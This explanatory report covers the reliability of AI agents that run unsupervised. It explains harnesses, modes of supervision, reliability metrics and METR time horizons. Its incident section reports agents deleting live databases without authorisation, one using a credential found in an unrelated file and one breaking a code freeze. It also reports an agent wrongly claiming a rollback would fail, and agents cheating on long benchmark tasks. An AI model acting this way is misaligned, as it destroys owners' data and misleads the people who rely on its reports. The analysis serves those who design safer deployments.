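# Reliability of AI agents that run without supervision: judging young agent software and deciding when to widen autonomy

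## What an unsupervised agent is and how its software is built

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, inside software that lets it use tools and act on files, accounts or services. Programmers use agents to write and test code. Companies use them to prepare insurance paperwork, help sales staff and investigate failures in their computer systems. Unlike a chatbot, an agent keeps working without waiting for a new message after each answer. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes agents working independently for minutes or hours.

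A run is unattended when no person reviews the agent's actions before they take effect. The owner then depends on the agent's reliability, meaning how consistently, robustly and predictably it performs, and on software that may be only months old. Evidence about both comes from the public record of the software's defects and repairs, a period of supervised use, and tests of the safeguards meant to catch bad actions. Most of this evidence is hard to interpret without knowing what each part of an agent does.

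### The model and the harness

A language model takes in text and puts out text. On its own it cannot open a file or carry anything over from one call to the next. Those abilities come from the harness, the software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools, keeps its memory and enforces permissions. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the equation agent = model + harness, and counts all code and configuration outside the model as harness. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are harnesses for programming work. *SkVM* (2026), a paper on running the same instructions across different models and harnesses, also names the open-source projects OpenCode and OpenClaw.

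Suppose a developer tells an agent to free up space on a full disk. The harness assembles a prompt that starts with standing text about the agent's role, tools and rules of conduct, followed by any notes from earlier sessions and then the developer's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which replies with text. Part of that text is in a format the harness recognises as a tool call, here a command that lists the largest folders. The harness checks the call against its permission settings, classifies it as harmless, runs it, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again.

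The next reply contains a command to delete a folder called "old-backups". Depending on the settings, the harness runs the command, blocks it, or holds it until the developer approves it. If the command runs, the folder is deleted before the model generates any more text, and the harness adds the result to the conversation as it would for any other command.

Long tasks add a step to the loop, compaction, which *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) includes as one of six phases. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. After each tool result, the harness therefore measures the conversation and, if it has passed a certain length, compacts the history. The loop then repeats until the model replies with a final answer instead of a tool call. If the harness keeps notes for the next session, it stores them in a memory file.

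A rule for the agent can sit in the prompt or in a permission setting within this loop. A prompt rule such as "Never delete backups" influences the model's reply, but the model may still produce a command that deletes them. A permission setting is stronger because it is code that stops the command whatever the model wrote, as long as the code works. A fault in the harness can therefore disable a rule that the owner believes is in force.

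*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) treats the loop and context management as essential parts of a harness, and the verifier, which checks whether the agent accomplished the task, as optional. A harness without a verifier relies on the model's own report that it has finished, and that report deserves the same suspicion.

An agent's behaviour depends on both its model and its harness, the software around the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reviews evidence that changing the harness alters what the same model can do. According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), developers of leading models now also train them with particular harnesses, which makes the two more interdependent. A good track record is therefore evidence about one combination of model, harness and settings, and updating any of them weakens that evidence.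 *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents at work in companies, reports that one team kept old models running beside new ones because a newer model can break a workflow built around its predecessor.

### What the word "autonomy" covers

Autonomy is what an agent may do, and for how long, without a person's approval. People use the word for at least three things that vary independently: which actions the harness allows, how long the agent works between contacts with a person, and whether anyone checks the result.

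The time an agent runs between human contacts is a poor guide to risk unless one also knows its permissions. One of the agents that Pan and colleagues studied investigates incidents in live computer systems. It can read everything relevant but change nothing, and it writes bug reports for engineers to review. Such an agent could run all night and do little damage, whereas an agent with permission to email customers can do something irreversible in a single step.

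Checking code is separate from writing it. In April 2026 Google said that AI generated 75% of its new code, and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that engineers approve this code. The 75% measures only how much of the code AI wrote, so it would be the same if nobody reviewed it.

Stein, Cihon and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, propose assessing autonomy from the orchestration code, the part of the harness that runs the loop. They score the code for the impact the agent can have and the oversight it is under. An assessor can do this without running the agent, but the code shows only which settings are available. For example, it would include an approval step even if the user clicks "allow" without reading. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead treats autonomy as a property of a deployment, produced jointly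 by the model's behaviour, the user's habits and the product's design.

### Modes of supervision

The strictest common arrangement is an approval prompt for every action. The harness shows the command, and a person allows or refuses it. This is the default in Claude Code. Someone has to be present and attentive, because an agent that takes two hundred actions stops two hundred times.

Permission tiers reduce the interruptions. An agent might read files and run tests without asking, but need a person's approval to delete something or write outside the project folder. These rules are predictable but rather blunt, since a command that deletes a temporary file can look much like one that deletes the only copy of a database.

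An automatic action check uses a separate model or rule set, instead of a person, to allow or block each action. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that Google has developed a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent with protections against unintended actions such as deleting data. Whether such a check works better than human approval depends on what each misses.

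With confinement, the owner limits what any action can reach instead of having each action judged. Several teams in the study by Pan and colleagues let their agents write only inside a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) and ran rule-based checks before any change entered the real system. Others gave the agent the same access rights as the employee it was working for. Only one of the twenty teams let its agent explore freely, and the team kept that agent in a sandbox with rigorous automated tests.

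Under full auto-approval, the far end of the range, the harness runs every action as soon as the model requests it. The run is unattended by the definition above even if a user is watching and ready to stop it, because the user can interrupt only after an action has taken effect. A watching user can still limit the damage, but the harness's settings are the same whether or not anyone is watching.

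People can combine these modes. For example, a programming agent may run all night in a sandbox on full auto-approval, with nobody supervising its actions, and hand over a proposed change in the morning for a person to review before it takes effect.

### How to read a code repository

A harness is ordinary software, and outsiders learn most about its condition from its code repository, which holds the project's files and the history of every change to them. GitHub is the best-known host for repositories. The files may change many times a day, so most users run a release, which is a snapshot published under a version number by the maintainers, the people in charge of the project.

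An issue is a public report of a bug, question or request in the project's tracker. Anyone can file one on most open projects, and some turn out to be duplicates or misunderstandings. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, awaiting review. If the maintainers accept it, they merge it into the main version. A security advisory is a published notice of a vulnerability, a fault that an attacker could exploit. It usually names the affected releases and the first one with a fix.

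Suppose the permission check in the disk example has a fault that lets deletions through whenever a folder's name contains a space. A user who has lost files opens an issue. A developer traces the fault and opens a pull request, a maintainer merges it on Tuesday, and the next release comes out on Friday. From Tuesday to Friday, the repository lists the fault as fixed while users of the current release still have it. Users who never update have it indefinitely. If an attacker could have used the fault, the finder would normally have reported it privately, and the maintainers would have published an advisory once a fix was ready.

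Agents now also write code in these repositories. The share of GitHub projects with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, according to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code's own code, and that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, a pace that suggests automated reviewers. The team also holds that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code. An outsider who sees a merged pull request can conclude that the change passed the project's review, but not that a person read it.

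### How much autonomy agents get

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues collected data for the most detailed survey of working agents. They interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in full production and 6 in pilots with real users. They also sent a 47-question form to people who build agents and received 306 valid responses. Their main results use the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot.

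Sixty respondents reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. For 68% it was at most ten (the abstract's wording; the body of the paper has "fewer than 10"), and for 47% it was fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had also fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent prepares requests for insurance approval by looking up the coverage, reviewing medical necessity, and then identifying risks. It does each task by itself but cannot change the order or add a fourth. The teams chose to give up some capability in return for control because reliability was their main difficulty.

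With sixty answers, sampling error alone is about twelve percentage points either way, so the true share could be anywhere from 56% to 80%. The sample also skews towards the researchers' own professional networks. A "step" can be anything from a quick look at a file to a long computation. The interviewed teams that named their models were using ones from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced. The finding is best read as describing careful companies in 2025, when few agents ran for hours alone.

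Anthropic's February 2026 study has far more data, but only from the company's own products. For Claude Code, it measured the length of each turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the months of the study. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. Anthropic points out that the rise was smooth across model releases. Better models alone would have produced jumps, so users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements probably all contributed. The figures cover only interactive sessions, not agents started by a script or timer.

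More experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them on full auto-approval; by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action beforehand to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the data allow other explanations. The auto-approval curve includes only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more permissive from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many bad actions went through before a user stepped in.

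On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, it most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were requests for approval or confirmation. These pauses are useful, but they depend on the model detecting its own uncertainty, and owners cannot enforce them the way they can enforce a permission.

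For agents that other companies build on its models, Anthropic could see only individual tool calls, and it used Claude to classify 998,481 of them. Some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, appeared to be present for 80% of the calls, and a person appeared to be involved in some way for 73%. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on complex ones. About 8,000 of the calls (0.8%) looked irreversible.

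Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, partly because the evaluation group METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that this estimate is not directly comparable with its own measurements, because METR measures how hard a task is and Anthropic measures elapsed time. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate. An agent that fails half the time needs supervision, so people may be right to withhold some of that autonomy.

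Newer figures come mostly from AI companies' research staff, who have the strongest models and know them best. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. By November, when OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, as Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Performance varied widely by kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. An owner who went by the average would trust the agent too little to check training runs and far too much to do complex inference coding.

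Google DeepMind gave a similar account in October 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report on its new model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some components of the work are becoming automated, but humans remain involved.

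## Reliability and how it is measured

An agent's reliability consists of its consistency, robustness and predictability, and the severity of its failures should be reported separately alongside them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) derived these categories in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by comparing how engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control decide whether to depend on a system.

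Capability is what an agent can do at its best or on average. Most benchmarks report it as one success rate, from a single run of each task. That rate doesn't show whether the agent would succeed at the same tasks again, or how serious its failures are, which could range from badly formatted tables to deleted files. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which completes 90% of its tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unfit to work alone. A person reviewing an assistant's output can catch errors before they take effect, but an unattended run has no reviewer.

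They use "safety" narrowly, to mean limits on the damage when an ordinary task goes wrong. They leave out deliberate attacks and whether a model's goals match its user's, so an agent could score well on all their metrics while dependably pursuing the wrong goal. Reliability is also separate from uptime, the share of the time that a service is running and answering, because a service can answer every request for a year and get a tenth of them wrong. Outages affect an agent's reliability only through how the agent responds, such as by retrying a failed request or abandoning the task halfway.

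### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

The paper measures consistency, robustness, predictability and safety with twelve metrics. All run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| | Mix of actions | Similarity between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
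| | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average spread of cost, time and similar quantities, relative to their means |
| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy with injected faults ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio, with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Prompt | The same ratio, with reworded instructions |
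| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 − average severity in the tasks where it breaks one |

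Outcome consistency most clearly separates agents with equal success rates. A task solved in a fraction p of runs scores (2p − 1)², and an agent's outcome consistency is the average score across its tasks. Suppose agent A runs each of five tasks five times, always solving four and never solving the fifth. Its accuracy is 80%, and its outcome consistency is 1 because every task scores 1. Agent B runs each of three tasks five times and solves them 5, 4 and 3 times. Its accuracy is also 80%, but its tasks score 1, 0.36 and 0.04, so its outcome consistency is about 0.47.

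A's owner can find out which task fails, give it to a person and leave the other four to the agent. B's owner can't do this, because two of the three tasks work only some of the time. B's one advantage is that it solves every task at least once in five attempts. Researchers write pass@k for the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k for the share that it solves in all k attempts. A scores 80% on both pass@5 and pass^5, while B scores 100% on pass@5 and 33% on pass^5. For unattended runs, pass^k is the figure that matters, unless the harness has a dependable way to pick out the good attempt, such as a thorough set of automated tests.

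An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1 on outcome consistency, so the metric means little unless accuracy is reported with it. Running each task only five times also inflates the scores of erratic agents. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but its expected score over five runs is 0.2, because chance alone produces some lopsided results.

The two metrics for actions compare the routes an agent takes. In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a creative writing assistant would be useless if it produced the same story every time. The final paper lets users drop these two metrics for open-ended creative work. The case for variety is weaker for unattended agents. Even when every route ends in the right result, a new route may include an action the owner has never seen the agent take, so past runs are a poorer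 guide to the next one.

Robustness is the ratio of an agent's success rate under disrupted conditions to its success rate under normal ones. An agent that solves 80% of its tasks normally and 72% when some tool calls time out or return errors has a fault robustness of 0.9, as does an agent that drops from 40% to 36%. This keeps the metric separate from capability, but it also lets a weak agent get a perfect score.

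To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues sort an agent's answers into bins by stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin, and subtract the result from 1. If an agent states 90% confidence on ten tasks and solves seven, then states 60% on ten others and solves six, the gaps are 0.2 and 0. Their average is 0.1, so the agent's calibration is 0.9.

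An agent that states 80% confidence on every task and solves 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, with a score of 1, but its owner can't tell from its confidence which tasks to check. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence; guessing would give about 0.5. A rule such as "stop and ask below 70% confidence" works only if discrimination is good. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and the paper uses it alone as the score for predictability.

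The safety score is 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity). Here, 1 − compliance is the probability of a violation, and 1 − harm severity is the average severity of violations, with low, medium and high severity counted as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

The paper's overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because the worst violations are rare, and an average would hide them. An agent that scores 0.7 on each of the three dimensions and does something catastrophic in 1% of its tasks would have a safety score of 0.99, and including that in the average would raise its overall score from 0.70 to 0.77. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint. Their safety score has a milder form of the same problem, because an agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of its tasks also scores 0.99.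 An owner should therefore look at the number of severe violations as well as the score.

### Success over repeated runs and long chains

Small failure rates add up quickly when an agent works alone for a long time. If each run succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that ten runs all succeed is 0.9 to the 10th power, or 35%. The same applies to the steps within a job. If a job has a hundred independent steps and fails when any one of them fails, a success rate of 99% per step gives the job a 37% chance of success. To finish such a job nine times in ten, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

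Kirgis, a co-author of the Princeton paper, uses this reasoning in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026) to dismiss a 50% success rate on six-hour tasks as "essentially useless". At that rate, three tasks in a row would all succeed one time in eight. Kirgis prefers to look at 80% success, but even then all three would succeed only about half the time.

These calculations assume that failures are independent and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Real agents violate both assumptions, which sometimes makes them more reliable than calculated.

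Repeated runs of the same task tend to turn out alike. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and solved the rest on some attempts. METR runs each task six times, so if every run were an independent coin toss, the agent would have solved only 1.6% of the tasks all six times. An agent that repeats one job every night may therefore succeed much more often or much less often than its average success rate suggests, and a handful of trials on that job would show which.

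Within a single long run, dependence between steps is more often harmful. An agent that misreads a configuration file at step 3 may base the next fifty steps on that mistake. Compaction, which shortens the agent's history, can make this worse if it keeps the mistaken conclusion and drops the evidence against it.

An agent can complete more long jobs if it recovers from its errors. Suppose it still makes an error in 1% of steps but notices and repairs half of those errors before they do any harm. A hundred-step job then succeeds 61% of the time instead of 37%. If the agent repairs nine in ten errors, the job succeeds 90% of the time. A better checker can therefore raise the success rate of a long job as much as a better model can. But this calculation applies only to errors the agent can still undo, which excludes mistakes such as sending a customer the wrong email.

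A per-step success rate is a poor predictor of how an eight-hour run will go. Testing complete runs of the intended length is better, although proving a very low failure rate that way takes a great many runs.

### How 15 models scored

Rabanser and colleagues applied their metrics to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and tau-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which require web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning. Tau-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and can issue refunds or change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

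Every agent ran each task five times. Where the model allowed it, the team set the temperature to zero to remove deliberate randomness from the model's choice of words. Differences between runs then came from subtler causes, such as rounding in parallel computations and varying server load. In further runs, the team gave the agents five paraphrases of each instruction, injected faults with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats that the tools used. After each task, the agent rated its confidence. A language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules, so the safety results include that model's errors.

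Over 24 months, accuracy improved substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on tau-bench and close to zero on GAIA. The paper suggests that tau-bench's structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, though the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

Outcome consistency stayed low for all models, including the newest. It ranged from 30% to 75% in the essay on the draft, which covered 14 models. Readers later found a mistake in the calculation as the draft stated it, so that range is only a rough guide. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task.

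Injected faults and changed formats did little harm to most agents. Rewording the instructions did more, though how much varied considerably between models. One might expect the opposite, since a server error usually disrupts software more than a change of wording does. Someone who has tested a nightly instruction should therefore test it again after rewording it, even if the meaning is the same.

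The results for predictability were mixed. Calibration improved clearly in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. So on open-ended work, an agent's confidence can be right overall even if it doesn't flag the tasks it is about to get wrong. That is a problem whenever the agent decides when to call a person.

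Safety improved most visibly. The most capable model from each company broke the fewest rules on tau-bench, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation across all models.

Twenty-six tasks is a small sample. For an agent that solves 80% of them, the uncertainty about its success rate on similar tasks is up to 15 percentage points either way. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable because all of them did the same tasks. A more serious limit is that the team used only one harness for each benchmark. A harness that tests the agent's results and retries might make the same model considerably more consistent. The paper acknowledges both limits, and also that its choice of metrics is subjective. The study is good evidence that higher accuracy doesn't automatically make agents more reliable, but it doesn't show how reliable a particular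 product will be on its owner's work.

Agents looked much better calibrated on the 26 checked airline tasks than on all 50, because wrong answer keys in the full set had made confident, correct agents look overconfident. Anyone who builds a private test for an agent can also get the answer key wrong.

### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their essay that high-stakes autonomous work needs three to five "nines" of accuracy (99.9% to 99.999%) before reliability stops being an issue. They are answering the objection that nobody might care how an agent's failures were distributed if it succeeded at 99% of its tasks. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach three to five nines. For an agent that does 200 tasks a night, 99% accuracy means an average of two failures a night, 99.9% means one every five nights,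 and 99.999% means one every 500 nights.

The objection is stronger than this reply allows, at least for consistency, because an agent that almost never fails can't be very erratic. Under the formula, outcome consistency can't be lower than 0.96 at 99% accuracy, but it can be as low as 0.36 at 80%. Accuracy puts no similar limit on severity, since the one failure in a hundred can be a wrong date or a wiped disk. It also doesn't ensure robustness, because the agent may reach 99% only with the wording and conditions of the test.

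According to the essay, reliability is improving slowly relative to accuracy, but its progress may not be slow in absolute terms. Extending the draft's linear trend would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. The essay rejects that projection because going from 99% to 99.9% is probably about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. It presents this as a guess, and the guess is reasonable.

Newer evidence suggests that even the most capable models are still inconsistent on easy tasks. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models from leading providers on 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and each solved every family at least once.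 When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%. The best of the 18 models scored 7.6 percentage points lower on "every time" than on "at least once", and the worst scored 80 points lower.

The best models evidently could answer these questions but didn't do so every time. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts, so the exam concentrates on known weak spots and the 85.8% figure doesn't estimate performance on everyday work. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and an agent that works only with text and code would meet fewer such problems. The exam also leaves out tools and harnesses to isolate the model. In a real agent, a harness might catch some of these errors, but a long chain of steps would give them more chances to occur.

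### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR's time horizons are the most widely quoted measure of what agents can do alone, and they give some information about reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with 50% success. METR collects tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on most of them. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve gives a 50% and an 80% chance of success.

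The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as how long an agent can run unattended. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
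|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

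Anthropic cited a 50% horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but its 80% horizon is only 49 minutes. Across the six models, the 80% horizon is about four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but almost the same 80% horizon, so ranking models by their 50% horizon would mislead someone who needs dependable work.

According to METR, the 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at similar rates, which gives some support to the view that gains in capability eventually bring reliability. The horizons double about every 129 days, so a sixfold gap between them amounts to a delay of roughly 11 months. If the trend holds, models will succeed 80% of the time after that delay at tasks they now complete 50% of the time. But the gap doesn't close, and by then people will be giving agents longer tasks.

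For most unattended work, 80% reliability is still far too low. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending METR's fitted curve to 99% would put the early Mythos Preview's horizon at between three and four minutes. That figure is an illustration and shouldn't be used for planning, because the curve is least trustworthy at that end. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, whereas METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

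The published horizons are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is much better established than any single model's horizon.

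Cheating also makes the reliability of the strongest models harder to measure. Metavert reports that METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. When METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if runs with cheating were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. The lowest is the most relevant to an agent's owner, because a task that only appears to be done is a failure, and is harder to notice than a crash.

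METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work because they are self-contained, clearly specified and can be scored by a program. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of agents. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon for comparable models was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The size of the gap is open to dispute because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of capability instead of METR's own runs, and some of the tasks that staff gave to agents may have been impossible. Even if the true ratio were a third as large, a benchmark horizon would be a poor guide to how long a task an owner can safely hand over.

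METR has begun to address this with a new set of tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that models did worse on work that called for judgment than on coding. In one test, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

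## How unattended agents fail: incidents and causes

Accounts of failed runs that users and companies have published since mid-2025 show how an agent's mistake becomes a loss. Usually the model first makes an error, such as a wrong guess about what a command will delete. Then something outside the model, such as an overly powerful credential or a missing backup, lets the error do lasting harm. Owners can't repair the model, but they can often remove the outside cause.

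In some cases, the company behind the product has confirmed the main facts. In many others, the only account comes from the person who lost the data, who may be wrong about the cause even if the loss is real.

### Guessing instead of checking

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a test version of the software where mistakes shouldn't reach customers. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes the incident, mostly from the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company's cloud provider, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

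To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that authorizes the sender to give commands to an online service. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send Railway a single command. The volume held PocketOS's live database. Nine seconds later the database and its backups were gone, and rental companies could no longer find records for some of the people arriving to pick up cars.

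The model made at least two errors here. It deleted the volume without checking what it contained, and it used a credential that nobody had given it for this work. The second error is more worrying, because a staging environment protects customers only if whatever works there has no credentials for the live system. Crane adds that the project's configuration included explicit safety rules. Those rules were only instructions to the model, and nothing enforced them.

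Techzine, a technology news site, reports that the token was meant for a narrow purpose but gave broad permissions at Railway, that Railway's interface carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, and that the backups were on the same volume as the data. If the token's permissions had been narrower, the command would have failed. A confirmation step might not have helped, since an agent that can send a deletion command can often send the confirmation too. Separate backups would have shortened the outage but not prevented it.

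The sources disagree about how much data PocketOS lost. Techzine reported that the most recent restore point was months old and that PocketOS could not fully recover the data since then. Crane wrote about rebuilding records from payments, calendars and emails. Railway told Live Science that it had restored the data, and that it keeps disaster backups beyond those users can see. The accounts may describe different days. Even if Railway's account is right, PocketOS got its data back from copies that Crane does not seem to have been counting on.

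When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied, "I guessed instead of verifying." Confessions like this appear in many headlines about such incidents, but they are weak evidence about the cause. A model generates its explanation from the conversation so far, which by then includes the disaster and a question about what went wrong. Live Science notes that agents also tend to write text that appeases the user. The command log is much better evidence, because the harness records each command when it runs.

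### Breaking a freeze and misreporting the damage

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build applications by describing what they want. Lemkin had put the project under a "code and action freeze", so nothing in the live system was supposed to change. Fortune reported that the agent ran unauthorised commands anyway and deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

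The agent later attributed its actions to panic after database queries returned no results. Leaving aside the panic, it is plausible that the model took the empty results as a sign that the database was broken and tried to repair it. That reading relies on the agent's own explanation, so it deserves the same caution as the one at PocketOS.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data, which he could have lost permanently if he had believed the agent.

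The evidence doesn't establish that the Replit agent tried to cover up the deletion, although Gil (2026) describes it that way in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*. Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options, and a model with no information about the platform's backups could easily give the same confident, wrong answer. Whether the agent was hiding something or was only mistaken, the owner's remedy is to check the state of the system directly instead of asking the agent.

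Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, which makes this one of the better-attested cases. Replit then introduced automatic separation between development and live databases, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Before these changes, an agent doing development work could write to the live database, which made the deletion possible. Lemkin's freeze seems to have been only an instruction, which the software had no means of enforcing.

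### Deleting too much during a small chore

The largest deletion by number of files came from a cleanup, and InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives the fullest account of it. In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code to repair software that analyses historical data on stock options. The agent was to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten of the eleven repair tasks went without trouble.

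The eleventh was to rebuild the test environment, which the developer called the "mirror". It contained 614 junctions that pointed to the developer's live files. A junction is a Windows folder that points to another folder, so a program that opens it sees the other folder's contents. While clearing out the old mirror, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted the files it found through them. It removed about 55,550 files, of which only some 7,300 were meant to go and 48,218 were live.

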